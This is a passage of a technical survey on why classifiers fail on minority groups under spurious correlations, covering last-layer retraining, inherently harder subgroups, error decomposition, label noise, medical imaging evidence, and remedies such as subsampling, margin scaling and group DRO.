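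They also tested the joined images of Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label in training, ordinary test accuracy on the worst group was 0%, and retraining the last layer couldn't recover the vehicles well. Retraining recovered the core feature when the lower half was a simpler image, such as another digit or a piece of clothing. With vehicles, recovery was almost complete when the digit matched the label in 99% of training examples. So simplicity bias can stop a network from learning the core feature, but in these tests it did so only when the correlation was perfect and the difference in complexity was large.

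### Limits of last-layer retraining

A network may have learned its core features before it saw the training set. The usual Waterbirds network starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) kept those weights and trained only a new last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the rest of the network on Waterbirds. Networks that started from random weights did poorly. Results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence about whether training with a misleading background teaches a network to recognise birds.

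Izmailov and colleagues also compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. Before the last layer was retrained, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. After retraining, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO had mostly improved the last layer, and its features were no better than those from ordinary training.

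Earlier studies had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that using new examples might be enough. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using pretrained image and language networks that they fine-tuned on the four benchmarks in the table. Retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but large improvements when it was better balanced.

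Some methods improve group balance without using group labels. For instance, making the two hair colours equally common in CelebA would raise the share of blond men from 0.9% to about 2.9%. These results fit the skew explanations well. A last layer trained on a frozen representation is a linear classifier, and it relies on the cue again if its training data contain the same skew.

A new last layer can also fail to separate features that the representation has mixed. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a network on images that joined digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. They replaced each half of an image with the same half of another and measured how much the output changed. The photograph, the core feature, accounted for 69.9% of the total change after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data where the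 digit carried no information.

Chew and Wang traced the remaining reliance on the digit to global average pooling. Before that step, the network's internal maps responded to the digit in some places and to the photograph in others. Pooling averages each map into a single number, which combines the two responses. When they replaced the average with a learned weighting of locations, trained together with the last layer, the photograph's share of influence on the output rose to 95.2%. A lower share doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

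Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that image networks largely separate the core feature from the cue by the last layer. They retrained that layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue, and found that few neurons had large weights both times. The findings may be compatible, because a neuron can respond to both halves of an image and still be useful for predicting only one. The amount of mixing may also vary between models. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) assumes in its theory that a weaker model's representation heavily mixes the core and group features, while a stronger model's partly separates them.

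Researchers could locate the fault by comparing a network whose last layer has been retrained with a whole network trained on balanced data. If both do equally well on the minority, the original fault was in the final classifier. If a gap remains even with plenty of balanced data and a more flexible classifier in place of the linear one, the fault is more likely to be in the representation. Waterbirds points to the final classifier, since retraining the last layer gives 92.9% and Kirichenko and colleagues' network trained on balanced pictures reached 91.9%. The joined digits and vehicles with a perfect correlation point to the representation.

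The comparison would be most informative for networks trained without pretraining on data with a very rare minority. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis suggests that such networks may never learn the core feature, in which case a new last layer would have little information about it to use.

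## The view that some subgroups are harder in themselves

Images of some groups may contain less of the information a network needs to classify them, and better training cannot supply what is missing. Abdominal ultrasound scans of obese patients, for example, tend to have lower quality, so a network that ignored every misleading cue might still make more mistakes on them.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) describes several reasons a subgroup can be harder to classify in itself. Measurements can be noisier, as with ultrasound. Information can also be missing. For example, hormone levels matter for many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women, so a model without them has a harder task with female patients. Labels can be less accurate, for instance if doctors overlook a disease more often in one group.

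The core feature can also look different at test time, perhaps because a new hospital sees patients at an earlier stage of disease. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) describes a 2019 competition to classify skin images. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, was 82.0% on familiar kinds of images but 58.8% on a data set meant to better reflect clinical variety. Diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult.

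Nagarajan and colleagues exclude all these cases by requiring a core feature that predicts the label perfectly and remains stable under distribution shift, so their theorems are not evidence for or against this view.

### Why the best classifier uses a cue

As we have seen, even the most accurate classifier uses the background when shape is noisy. This can be very costly for the minority. Suppose two kinds of bird are equally common, and the core value x follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on +1 for one kind and −1 for the other. The cue c is also +1 or −1, and it agrees with the label for 90% of birds, whatever their shape. The log-odds that a bird belongs to the +1 class are then

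2x/σ² + c ln 9.

The most accurate classifier predicts +1 when this sum is positive. The cue moves its boundary from x = 0 to −1.10σ² on one background and +1.10σ² on the other, so the background has more influence when the shapes are noisier.

| Noise in the core feature (σ) | Error using shape alone, either group | Best classifier's error, majority | Best classifier's error, minority | Best classifier's error, overall |
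|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.3% | 95.5% | 9.9% |

These figures are for a classifier with unlimited training data, so memorisation and early stopping don't affect them. More data wouldn't help the minority, but a more precise measurement of shape would. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the minority's error from 54% to 7%.

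The minority here is no harder to classify by shape, the core feature, since a classifier that used shape alone would do equally well on both groups. The noise affects every bird equally, but the best response to it shifts most of the errors onto the minority. For the minority to be harder in itself, its measurements would have to be noisier. If σ were 2 for the minority and 1 for the majority, a classifier with its boundary at x = 0 would mislabel 31% of the minority and 16% of the majority, however common each group was.

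### Splitting a group's error into three parts

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a way to separate such causes. They imagine training the same kind of model on many random training sets, and they write the expected error of group a as

error_a = noise_a + bias_a + variance_a.

- Noise is the error of the best possible prediction from the available inputs.
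- Bias is the error that comes from a difference between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one. The typical prediction is the average over training sets, or the majority vote if the output is a class.
- Variance is the error that comes from predictions changing between training sets. It is usually larger when a group has few examples. For classification it can be negative, because a departure from a wrong typical prediction makes the answer right.

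The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. These differences can cancel, so two groups with equal error may still have different sources of error.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors across them only if developers measure something new or add bias or variance, which makes predictions worse than they could be.

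However, noise is irreducible only for a particular set of inputs and mix of groups, so a group with more noise isn't always harder to classify from the core feature. In the example with σ = 1, the best classifier's error is 52 points higher on the minority, and the whole gap counts as noise in the decomposition if the classifier isn't told the group. (Group and background together determine the label, so telling it the group would give the label away.) Using shape alone closes the gap but raises the overall error from 7% to 16%.

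The three parts need different remedies. The table combines suggestions from Chen and colleagues and from Petersen and colleagues, who add label errors as a separate problem.

| Cause of the gap | Sign to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The group's error levels off at a higher value as data grow, even with flexible models | Measure additional or different variables |
| Variance | The group's error is still falling as data grow | Collect more examples, or use a simpler model |
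| Bias | A more flexible model narrows the gap | Use that model, or a separate model for each group |
| Wrong labels | Experts who recheck the labels disagree with them more often in one group | Correct the labels, or predict a better-recorded outcome |

Chen and colleagues train on samples of increasing size n and fit a curve, αn^(−β) + δ, to each group's error to see whether the error levels off. The constant δ combines noise with any bias that would remain with unlimited data. It is hard to estimate because the shrinking term, αn^(−β), usually dominates at practical sample sizes. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also warns that researchers often can't estimate noise or bias directly because they don't know the best possible classifier.

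In one test, Chen and colleagues used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The model missed about 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank this gap by 40%, but the fitted curves suggest that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, so more detailed job categories might help.

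However, men were the harder group by overall error. By one estimate, the noise was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. In a different task, predicting book ratings from reviews, the model did worse on books by women. The curves suggested that more reviews of such books might remove the gap entirely.

Rare groups are not always the hardest to classify. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 70.8%.

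### Equal noise, unequal error

Groups can have unequal errors even when everyone's measurements are equally noisy. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) shows this for linear regression, which predicts a number by fitting a straight line. In the paper's example, the true value has mean 1 and variance 0.5 in a common group, and mean 4 and variance 1 in a group half as common. The model's input is each value plus random noise of variance 1.

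Even with unlimited data, the best line has a slope of 8/11 instead of 1, because extreme measurements are partly noise. The line pulls predictions towards the overall average of 2, which is closer to the common group. Predictions for the rarer group are therefore 0.55 too low on average, and that group's mean squared error is 0.90, compared with 0.64 for the common group.

Giving the model each person's group lowers these errors to 0.52 and 0.34. But for the same measurement, the model now predicts a value 1.8 higher for someone in the rarer group than for someone in the common group. If the groups' true averages later became equal, the model would still add this difference, which would then be a mistake. Group membership would then act like the background in Waterbirds, a cue the model uses because the core feature is noisy.

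Khani and Liang also added noise to real data on law students, 86% of whom were white. The noise widened the gap in squared error between white and non-white students when the model had no access to race. It did not widen the gap between men and women, two groups with similar averages, variances and sizes.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can increase reliance on a cue even when they are equally common in every group. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) extends the memorisation argument to explain this. It compares a linear classifier that uses the core feature with one that uses the cue. Both can use noise inputs to memorise exceptions.

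Suppose 950 of 1,000 examples belong to the majority. If every label is correct, the core classifier has nothing to memorise and the cue classifier must memorise the 50 minority examples. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, the core classifier must memorise all 100 mislabelled examples. The cue classifier must memorise the 95 mislabelled majority examples and the 45 correctly labelled minority examples, 140 in total. It doesn't need to memorise the 5 mislabelled minority examples, because their labels agree with the cue. The core classifier's advantage therefore shrinks from 50 examples to 40.

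In general, the core classifier's advantage is n(1 − p)(1 − 2η) examples, where n is the size of the training set, p the majority share and η the share of wrong labels. Qiao and Low prove that the cue classifier probably has the smaller weights overall if the core feature requires enough extra weight to outweigh this advantage. Gradient descent favours small weights, so label noise makes reliance on the cue more likely, while a larger training set makes it less likely.

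A simulation with 1,000 examples, 99% of them from the majority, was consistent with this. The classifier labelled new minority examples almost perfectly when the training labels were clean, but as Qiao and Low added wrong labels, its error rose much faster on the minority than on the majority.

Qiao and Low also changed 10% of the training labels in image data sets. With ordinary training that gave the four groups equal weight, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. These drops don't show that the networks relied more on the cue, since wrong labels can lower accuracy in other ways. They also doubt that the theorem's conditions always hold for photographs.

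Label errors can also occur mainly in one group. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a network to classify breast tissue as dense or not dense in about 190,000 mammograms from three makes of scanner. For one make at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense.

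When the researchers did this to Fujifilm images, which made up 2.7% of the data, the network's detection rate for dense Fujifilm images fell from 92.3% to 75.0%. The rate for the other makes changed by less than one percentage point. The network could tell the scanners apart, so it could learn the wrong rule for one make only. When the researchers instead mislabelled patients in a randomly chosen third of the images, which the network couldn't recognise as a group, detection hardly changed in any third. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) found that medical data sets vary widely in how easily a network can recognise patient groups, so the same labelling error may do much more harm in some data sets than in others.

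Errors in the validation labels can reduce detection even more than errors in the training labels. Stanley and colleagues used the validation labels to choose the score above which the network classified an image as dense. Hologic images made up 89% of the data. When their training labels were wrong, the network still detected 89.8% of dense Hologic images if the validation labels were correct, but only 51.8% if the validation labels had the same errors.

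Random errors in the test labels can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of patients in each of two groups. If 10% of one group's test labels are wrong at random, the model's measured accuracy for that group will be 86%. Systematic errors can hide a real gap, because a model that has learned doctors' mistakes will match test labels that contain the same mistakes.

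### Evidence from chest X-rays

Petersen and colleagues discuss a chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues in which images of women seem harder in themselves to classify. A network trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A shortage of female patients can't explain this, but breast tissue might, because it casts a shadow over the lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this shadow also causes difficulty for human radiologists.

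In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested the anatomical explanation on two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. They used one image per patient and trained networks on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women. For pneumothorax, the networks did better on men in NIH at every training mix, but better on women in CheXpert. Cropping out the lower two fifths of each image, which removed the breasts, didn't close the gap. If anatomy were the main cause, we would expect the gap to favor the same sex in both collections.

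Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a more likely cause. Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, and the networks had learned to use the drain as a cue. In CheXpert, the researchers compared the networks' performance on men and women by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The difference was statistically significant in an ordinary test set (p < 0.001), but not after they made drains equally common in men and women (p > 0.1).

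The drains may also explain why the gap changes direction. Among NIH patients with pneumothorax, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain, which makes the disease easier to detect in men. Among CheXpert patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one, which should cause more false alarms in men. A non-significant difference may still be real, and the sexes also differed in their other diseases. Still, much of the gap that looked anatomical seems to have come from drains acting as a spurious cue.

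Comparing accuracy with each group's share of the data isn't enough to separate these causes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a network did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were less common in training. But Petersen and colleagues point out that older patients more often have several diseases at once, and that a study of standard chest X-ray collections found the most label errors in the oldest group. Too little data, missing information and wrong labels could therefore all contribute to the lower accuracy for older patients.

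### Changing a group's share of the data

A more direct test is to vary a group's share while keeping the size of the training set fixed. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues did this for chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying the share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained each network on a random sample, then retrained its last layer on the different mixes.

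The results varied widely. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any, but the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its retraining data included none of them. For groups with low initial accuracy, a larger share of the retraining data often hardly improved accuracy.

Alloula and colleagues found that the effect depended on how differently the network represented the groups. They proved that if the distributions of two groups' representations differ by at most ε among patients with the same diagnosis, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The difference is measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When they trained whole networks, the effects were up to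 ten times as large but still tended to be greater for groups that the network represented more differently.

They then adapted two large models that other researchers had trained on more than a million radiology images each. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect on accuracy. Balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the imaging procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points.

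Other recent studies also found that balancing or cleaning up the images closes only part of a performance gap. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (2026) examined pneumonia detection using training data that were 57% male. Balanced sampling alone left an AUROC gap of 0.027 between the sexes. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a network to hide a patient's sex from a second model, left a gap of 0.003. But after the full debiasing procedure, the gap in the share of pneumonia cases detected was wider than before.

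*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) studied networks that outline the heart in MRI scans. Cropping the scans reduced the difference in accuracy between Black and White patients but didn't remove it. The groups' images still differed within the heart region, so the remaining gap could come from too few training examples, a real difference in difficulty, or both.

### Who is harmed when the causes are confused

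If a group's scans lack the necessary information, collecting thousands more of the same scans will cost money and barely reduce the error. Patients in that group will continue to receive wrong diagnoses, perhaps from a model whose developers believe they have fixed the problem. These patients need a different measurement, such as a blood test or another kind of scan. Forcing the model to have equal error rates across groups won't help them either, and may only make the model worse for other patients, which Petersen and colleagues call "leveling down".

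The opposite mistake is to call a group inherently hard when the cause of the errors can be fixed. If researchers had accepted that women's X-rays are simply harder to read, they would have had little reason to look for chest drains. Alloula and colleagues warn against misusing their findings to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups. The findings show that giving a group a larger share of similar data may not help it, but better labels or new measurements still might.

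Petersen and colleagues therefore recommend checking for label errors and for other differences between the groups, such as age, before choosing a remedy. They cite a study by Daneshjou and colleagues in which skin-disease models did worse on darker skin. Further training on diverse images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly reduced the gap, so most of it was not inherent. The new data had both more variety and better labels, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

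## Whether reweighting, discarding data or changing margins repairs the failure

When a group's errors come from what the classifier learned rather than from poor images, developers may be able to fix them with the training data they already have. They can *upsample* the minority group by repeating its examples until the groups are equal in size, or *upweight* it by multiplying its loss, which has the same effect on average. They can also *subsample* the majority group by discarding examples until it is as small as the minority, or change the loss to require larger margins for minority examples.

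The explanations lead to different predictions about these remedies, so the results are also evidence about the explanations.

| Remedy | If the cause is statistical skew | If the cause is geometric skew | If the cause is memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling the minority | Works | Helps early in training, then fades | Helps early in training, then fades |
| Weak weight decay | Helps | No effect | Little effect |
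| Larger margins for the minority | Harmful early in training | Works if well tuned | Helps only partly |
| Subsampling the majority | Works | Works if the groups' nearest examples end up equally far from the boundary | Works, because half of the examples are now exceptions to the cue |

On the easy-feature view, balancing the groups should also help a network learn the core feature, because the cue no longer weakens the training signal for that feature. If a group's images lack the information needed to classify them, no remedy in the table can supply it.

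### Repeating minority examples

In the earlier example, where the nearest majority and minority birds have core values of 0.2 and 1, the core weight w and cue weight s must satisfy 0.2w + s ≥ 1 and w − s ≥ 1. Copying the minority bird 18 times only repeats the second condition, so w is still 1.667 and s is still 0.667.

Copying does change how training gets there. Suppose these two birds are the whole training set, with enough copies that both count equally. At first their gradients on the cue weight cancel, so it stays at zero while the core weight grows. The core weight gives the majority bird only a fifth of the minority bird's margin, so the majority bird soon has the larger loss and the cue weight starts to rise. The ratio of the cue weight to the core weight therefore starts at 0 and rises towards 0.4. Without the copies, and with 95% of the examples in the majority, it would start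 at 3.75 and fall towards the same value.

The effect of upweighting fades for the same reason. Under the exponential loss, multiplying a minority example's loss by 19 is the same as subtracting ln 19, or about 2.9, from its margin. That subtraction matters a great deal when margins are around 3, but it hardly matters once they reach around 300.

Idrissi and colleagues tested upsampling on a linear task with a nearly noiseless core feature, a much stronger cue that usually agreed with the label, and 1,200 noise inputs. Upsampling gave good worst-group accuracy only if they stopped training at the right time.

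Large pretrained networks show a similar decline. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) fine-tuned such networks on CelebA and on the online comments of CivilComments, balancing the classes instead of the groups. With both upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training runs and finished no better than without balancing. CelebA has 5.7 times as many pictures of non-blond people as of blond people, so balancing the classes shows the network each picture of a blond man 5.7 times as often as each picture of a non-blond person. The paper attributes the collapse to overfitting on the few pictures of blond men. That is plausible, but the geometric explanation also predicts a decline.

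### Weight decay

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to remedy the statistical skew when nobody knows which examples belong to the minority. They reason that it makes gradient descent converge to the max-margin classifier much faster. Weight decay can't remove the geometric skew, because under that skew the max-margin classifier itself relies on the cue.

The penalty also changes the solution that training converges to, so its strength matters. Suppose we add a penalty of (λ/2)(w² + s²) to the exponential loss on the four-point data, with 90% of the examples in the majority. A very large λ keeps both weights close to zero, where every example contributes about equally to the gradient. The classifier then has the same direction as after the first step of ordinary training, with a cue weight 0.8 times the core weight. Reducing that ratio to 0.1 requires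 a λ of about 0.000003.

Sagawa and colleagues found that strong penalties harmed ordinary training. On Waterbirds, raising the penalty coefficient from its usual 0.0001 to 1 lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit all its training pictures, and its fit suffered most on the minority. It labelled only 35.7% of the worst group's training pictures correctly. On CelebA, a coefficient of 0.1 lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%.

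### Larger margins for the minority

For the geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues propose a "balanced" max-margin classifier, which multiplies each minority margin by a constant c below 1 before taking the smallest margin. This makes the minority artificially harder to fit, to compensate for the majority being harder to fit using the core feature.

In the example with two birds, the minority's condition becomes c(w − s) ≥ 1. The table shows the resulting classifiers.

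| c | Core weight | Cue weight | New birds mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 | On the rare background, core values below 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | On the rare background, core values below 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | −0.83 | On the usual background, core values below 0.09 |

Nagarajan and colleagues say that c should be "sufficiently small", but it can also be too small. At 0.1, the classifier treats the usual background as evidence against the correct class and starts misclassifying majority examples. The best value here is 0.2, the ratio of the two nearest core values. In photographs, nobody can measure that ratio without first separating shape from background, so developers have to tune c.

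Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, put the same idea into a loss function that gradient descent can minimise. For an example with margin m, their *vector-scaling loss* is

ω log(1 + e^ι e^(−Δm)).

The weight ω multiplies the loss, ι shifts the margin and Δ scales it. All three can differ between groups. Upweighting changes only ω.

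They proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, Δ affects the direction of the final classifier but ω and ι do not. If Δ is 1 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, minority examples need margins five times as large, which gives the weights (5, 0) in the table. In a simulation with 100 examples, up to 300 inputs and a minority class of 10%, changing ι led to the ordinary max-margin classifier, while changing Δ gave a lower error, averaged over the two classes.

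However, a small Δ for the minority worsens the statistical skew at the start of training. When all the margins are zero, each example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to its Δ, so lowering Δ from 1 to 0.2 for minority examples cuts their contribution to a fifth. In the four-point data with a 95% majority, this raises the ratio of cue weight to core weight after the first step from 0.90 to 0.98.

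The shift ι can correct this. If ι is ln 19 for the minority and −ln 19 for the majority, the initial gradient from each minority example, relative to that from a majority example, is 19 times what it would be without the shift. This exactly offsets the imbalance when the majority makes up 95% of the data. Offsetting a Δ of 0.2 as well requires another factor of five, which could come from ω. Kini and colleagues therefore include both ι and Δ in the same loss, using ι for its effect early in training and Δ for its effect late in training.

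In the slides for their later talk, Nagarajan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They say that upsampling fixes only the statistical failure, while scaling the margins addresses the geometric failure but may leave the statistical one in place when training stops early. They recommend combining approaches, and warn that upsampling overfits and that scaling the margins helps only partly when the data have many dimensions.

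Memorisation is one reason scaling might help only partly. In the earlier task with 1,000 examples, 298 noise inputs and a single exception to the cue, suppose the exception needs a margin of 5 instead of 1. The classifier can still rely on the cue and fit the exception with larger noise weights, because this takes a weight vector of length about 0.5, while ignoring the cue takes a length of at least 1. It would still mislabel new exceptions.

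*Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) proposes a version that needs no group labels for training. It estimates each group's share of the data from the outputs of an ordinarily trained network, then uses those shares to adjust the scores in the loss. The paper presents this loss as a remedy for both skews. But the loss builds on an adjustment that adds a constant to each score, and Kini and colleagues' theorem implies that such constants can't change the final direction of a linear classifier. If the loss reduces the geometric skew, this is probably because training stops before the classifier reaches that direction.

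### Discarding majority examples

Subsampling keeps all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from every other group. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA.

Discarding data can remove the geometric skew because it probably discards the few majority examples closest to the boundary. If 56 of 1,057 majority birds remain, the bird with a core value of 0.2 has a 5% chance of being kept. If the nearest remaining majority bird has a core value of 1, like the nearest minority bird, the max-margin classifier has a core weight of 1 and a cue weight of 0. It makes the same predictions as the balanced classifier with weights (5, 0), and it labels the discarded bird correctly. If the nearest remaining majority bird had a core value of 0.8 instead, the cue weight would still be only 0.11.

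Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that whether the larger group reaches closer to the boundary depends on the tails of the data. The largest of 56 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.3, and the largest of 1,057 averages about 3.3. For draws spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the largest of 56 is already within about 0.02 of the upper limit on average, so 1,000 more draws make almost no difference.

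Their main theorem for groups assumes that all four groups have the same round distribution around different centres. The centres lie a distance μ from zero along the core feature and a distance ψ from zero along the cue. Let X_maj and X_min be how far the majority and minority groups spread from their centres. A classifier of length 1 that gives the cue a weight s, and the core feature a weight w, has these smallest margins:

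- majority: wμ + sψ − X_maj
- minority: wμ − sψ − X_min.

If X_maj − X_min is at least 2ψ, the minority's smallest margin is never below the majority's, whatever the value of s. The minority examples then don't affect the max-margin classifier, which weights the cue as it would without them, with a cue-to-core weight ratio of ψ/μ. Smaller differences in spread tilt the classifier less. Setting the two margins equal gives a cue weight of (X_maj − X_min)/(2ψ), capped at the weight the cue would have without a minority.

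With bounded data, the difference in spread shrinks to zero as both groups grow, and the classifier converges to one that uses only the core feature.

Theorem 1 bounds the cue's weight but does not establish which distributions make its lower bound positive. Chaudhuri and colleagues fill this gap by deriving the reliance on the cue from the shape of the distribution, though under strong assumptions. For data with bell-curve tails, the classes must move further apart as the sample grows, because otherwise no linear classifier could separate them.

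The theory also shows that when two classes of different sizes are spread evenly over a fixed range, subsampling has at least about a 1 in 16 chance of giving a worst-class error no lower than training on all the data would.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested subsampling on photographs by retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were almost the same when they reduced the network's 2,048 outputs to the four combinations that varied most, which is closer to the low-dimensional setting of the theory. Histograms of these combinations had tails and didn't look evenly spread. This is consistent with the tail explanation, but balancing the data also removes the statistical skew, so the gains don't show how much the tails contributed.

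### Minimising the worst group's loss

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa and colleagues train it by keeping a weight q for each group and repeating four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's q by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η is a small step size.
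3. Rescale the q values so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's q.

With four groups, each group's weight q starts at 0.25. If the step size η is 0.1 and a waterbird on land has a loss of 2, its group's q rises to 0.29. Groups with high losses therefore get more weight in training until their losses fall.

The group DRO objective doesn't remove the geometric skew by itself. In the example with two birds, minimising the larger of the two losses means maximising the smaller of the two margins, which the max-margin classifier already does. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a worst-group loss close to zero, so group DRO can improve it little.

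Keeping the weights small changes this. Suppose there are 1,000 majority birds and 50 minority birds, all with a core value of 2 except the bird nearest the boundary in each group, which has a core value of 0.2 in the majority and 1 in the minority. With a core weight of 1, the typical birds contribute most of each group's average exponential loss, and the two losses are equal at a cue weight of about −0.01. With a core weight of 10, the nearest birds contribute most of each loss, and the losses are equal at a cue weight of 2.5. Penalties and early stopping should therefore help group DRO even though they harm ordinary training.

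Sagawa and colleagues' results fit this prediction well. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

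Even with a strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. With C at 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group must then have a lower loss to reach the same adjusted value, which generally means larger margins, as with the balanced margin. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With C at 4, it favoured the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

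Group DRO also did better than upweighting when both had tuned penalties and early stopping. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4% against 88.0% on Waterbirds, and 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA. The difference was largest on the sentence-pair task MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 77.7% and upweighting reached only 64.8%, which was slightly below ordinary training. Upweighting sets the weights in advance from the groups' sizes, and on MultiNLI it seems to have overemphasised a rare group that was easy to fit.

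### Simple balancing compared with group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods, tuning each one the same way as ordinary training, using a validation set with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
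| Upsampling classes | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Subsampling classes | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Upsampling groups | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Among the methods that use group labels in training, only group DRO's lead on MultiNLI was statistically significant. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI is unusual because its cue, the presence of negation words, helps with only a small share of the examples. About 7% of the training examples contain such a word.

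If geometric skew were the main cause and training ran to the end, subsampling groups should clearly outperform upsampling them. Here the two perform about equally well. That isn't strong evidence against the geometric explanation, because the researchers stopped each run at its best point, before upsampling's performance could decline. They recommend subsampling partly because its performance stays stable in long runs. It was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 33 for upsampling and 39 for group DRO.

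Subsampling classes did worse than ordinary training on three of the four data sets. On Waterbirds, making the classes equal in size means discarding about 70% of the landbirds, so only about 56 of the 184 landbirds shown on water remain. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* also found that discarding data this way can harm the minority group within the larger class, and it proposes a mixture of subsampling and upsampling.

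### Learning rates and data allocation

A larger learning rate, meaning a larger step in gradient descent, may provide some of the benefit. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* trained several kinds of network on data sets such as pairs of digits, where the dimmer digit determines the label and the brighter one is the cue. Minority examples made up 2.5% or 10% of the training data in most of these tasks. Networks trained with large learning rates relied more on the core feature and did better on test data where the cue carried no information. The paper also studies Waterbirds and CelebA, and finds that large learning rates compare favourably with other settings and forms of regularisation.

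Under the statistical explanation, larger steps should help somewhat, because the same number of steps covers more training time. But the improvement should be modest, because reliance on the cue fades slowly. The paper points to another mechanism, in which large steps make the network confidently wrong about minority examples, so these examples keep causing large weight updates.

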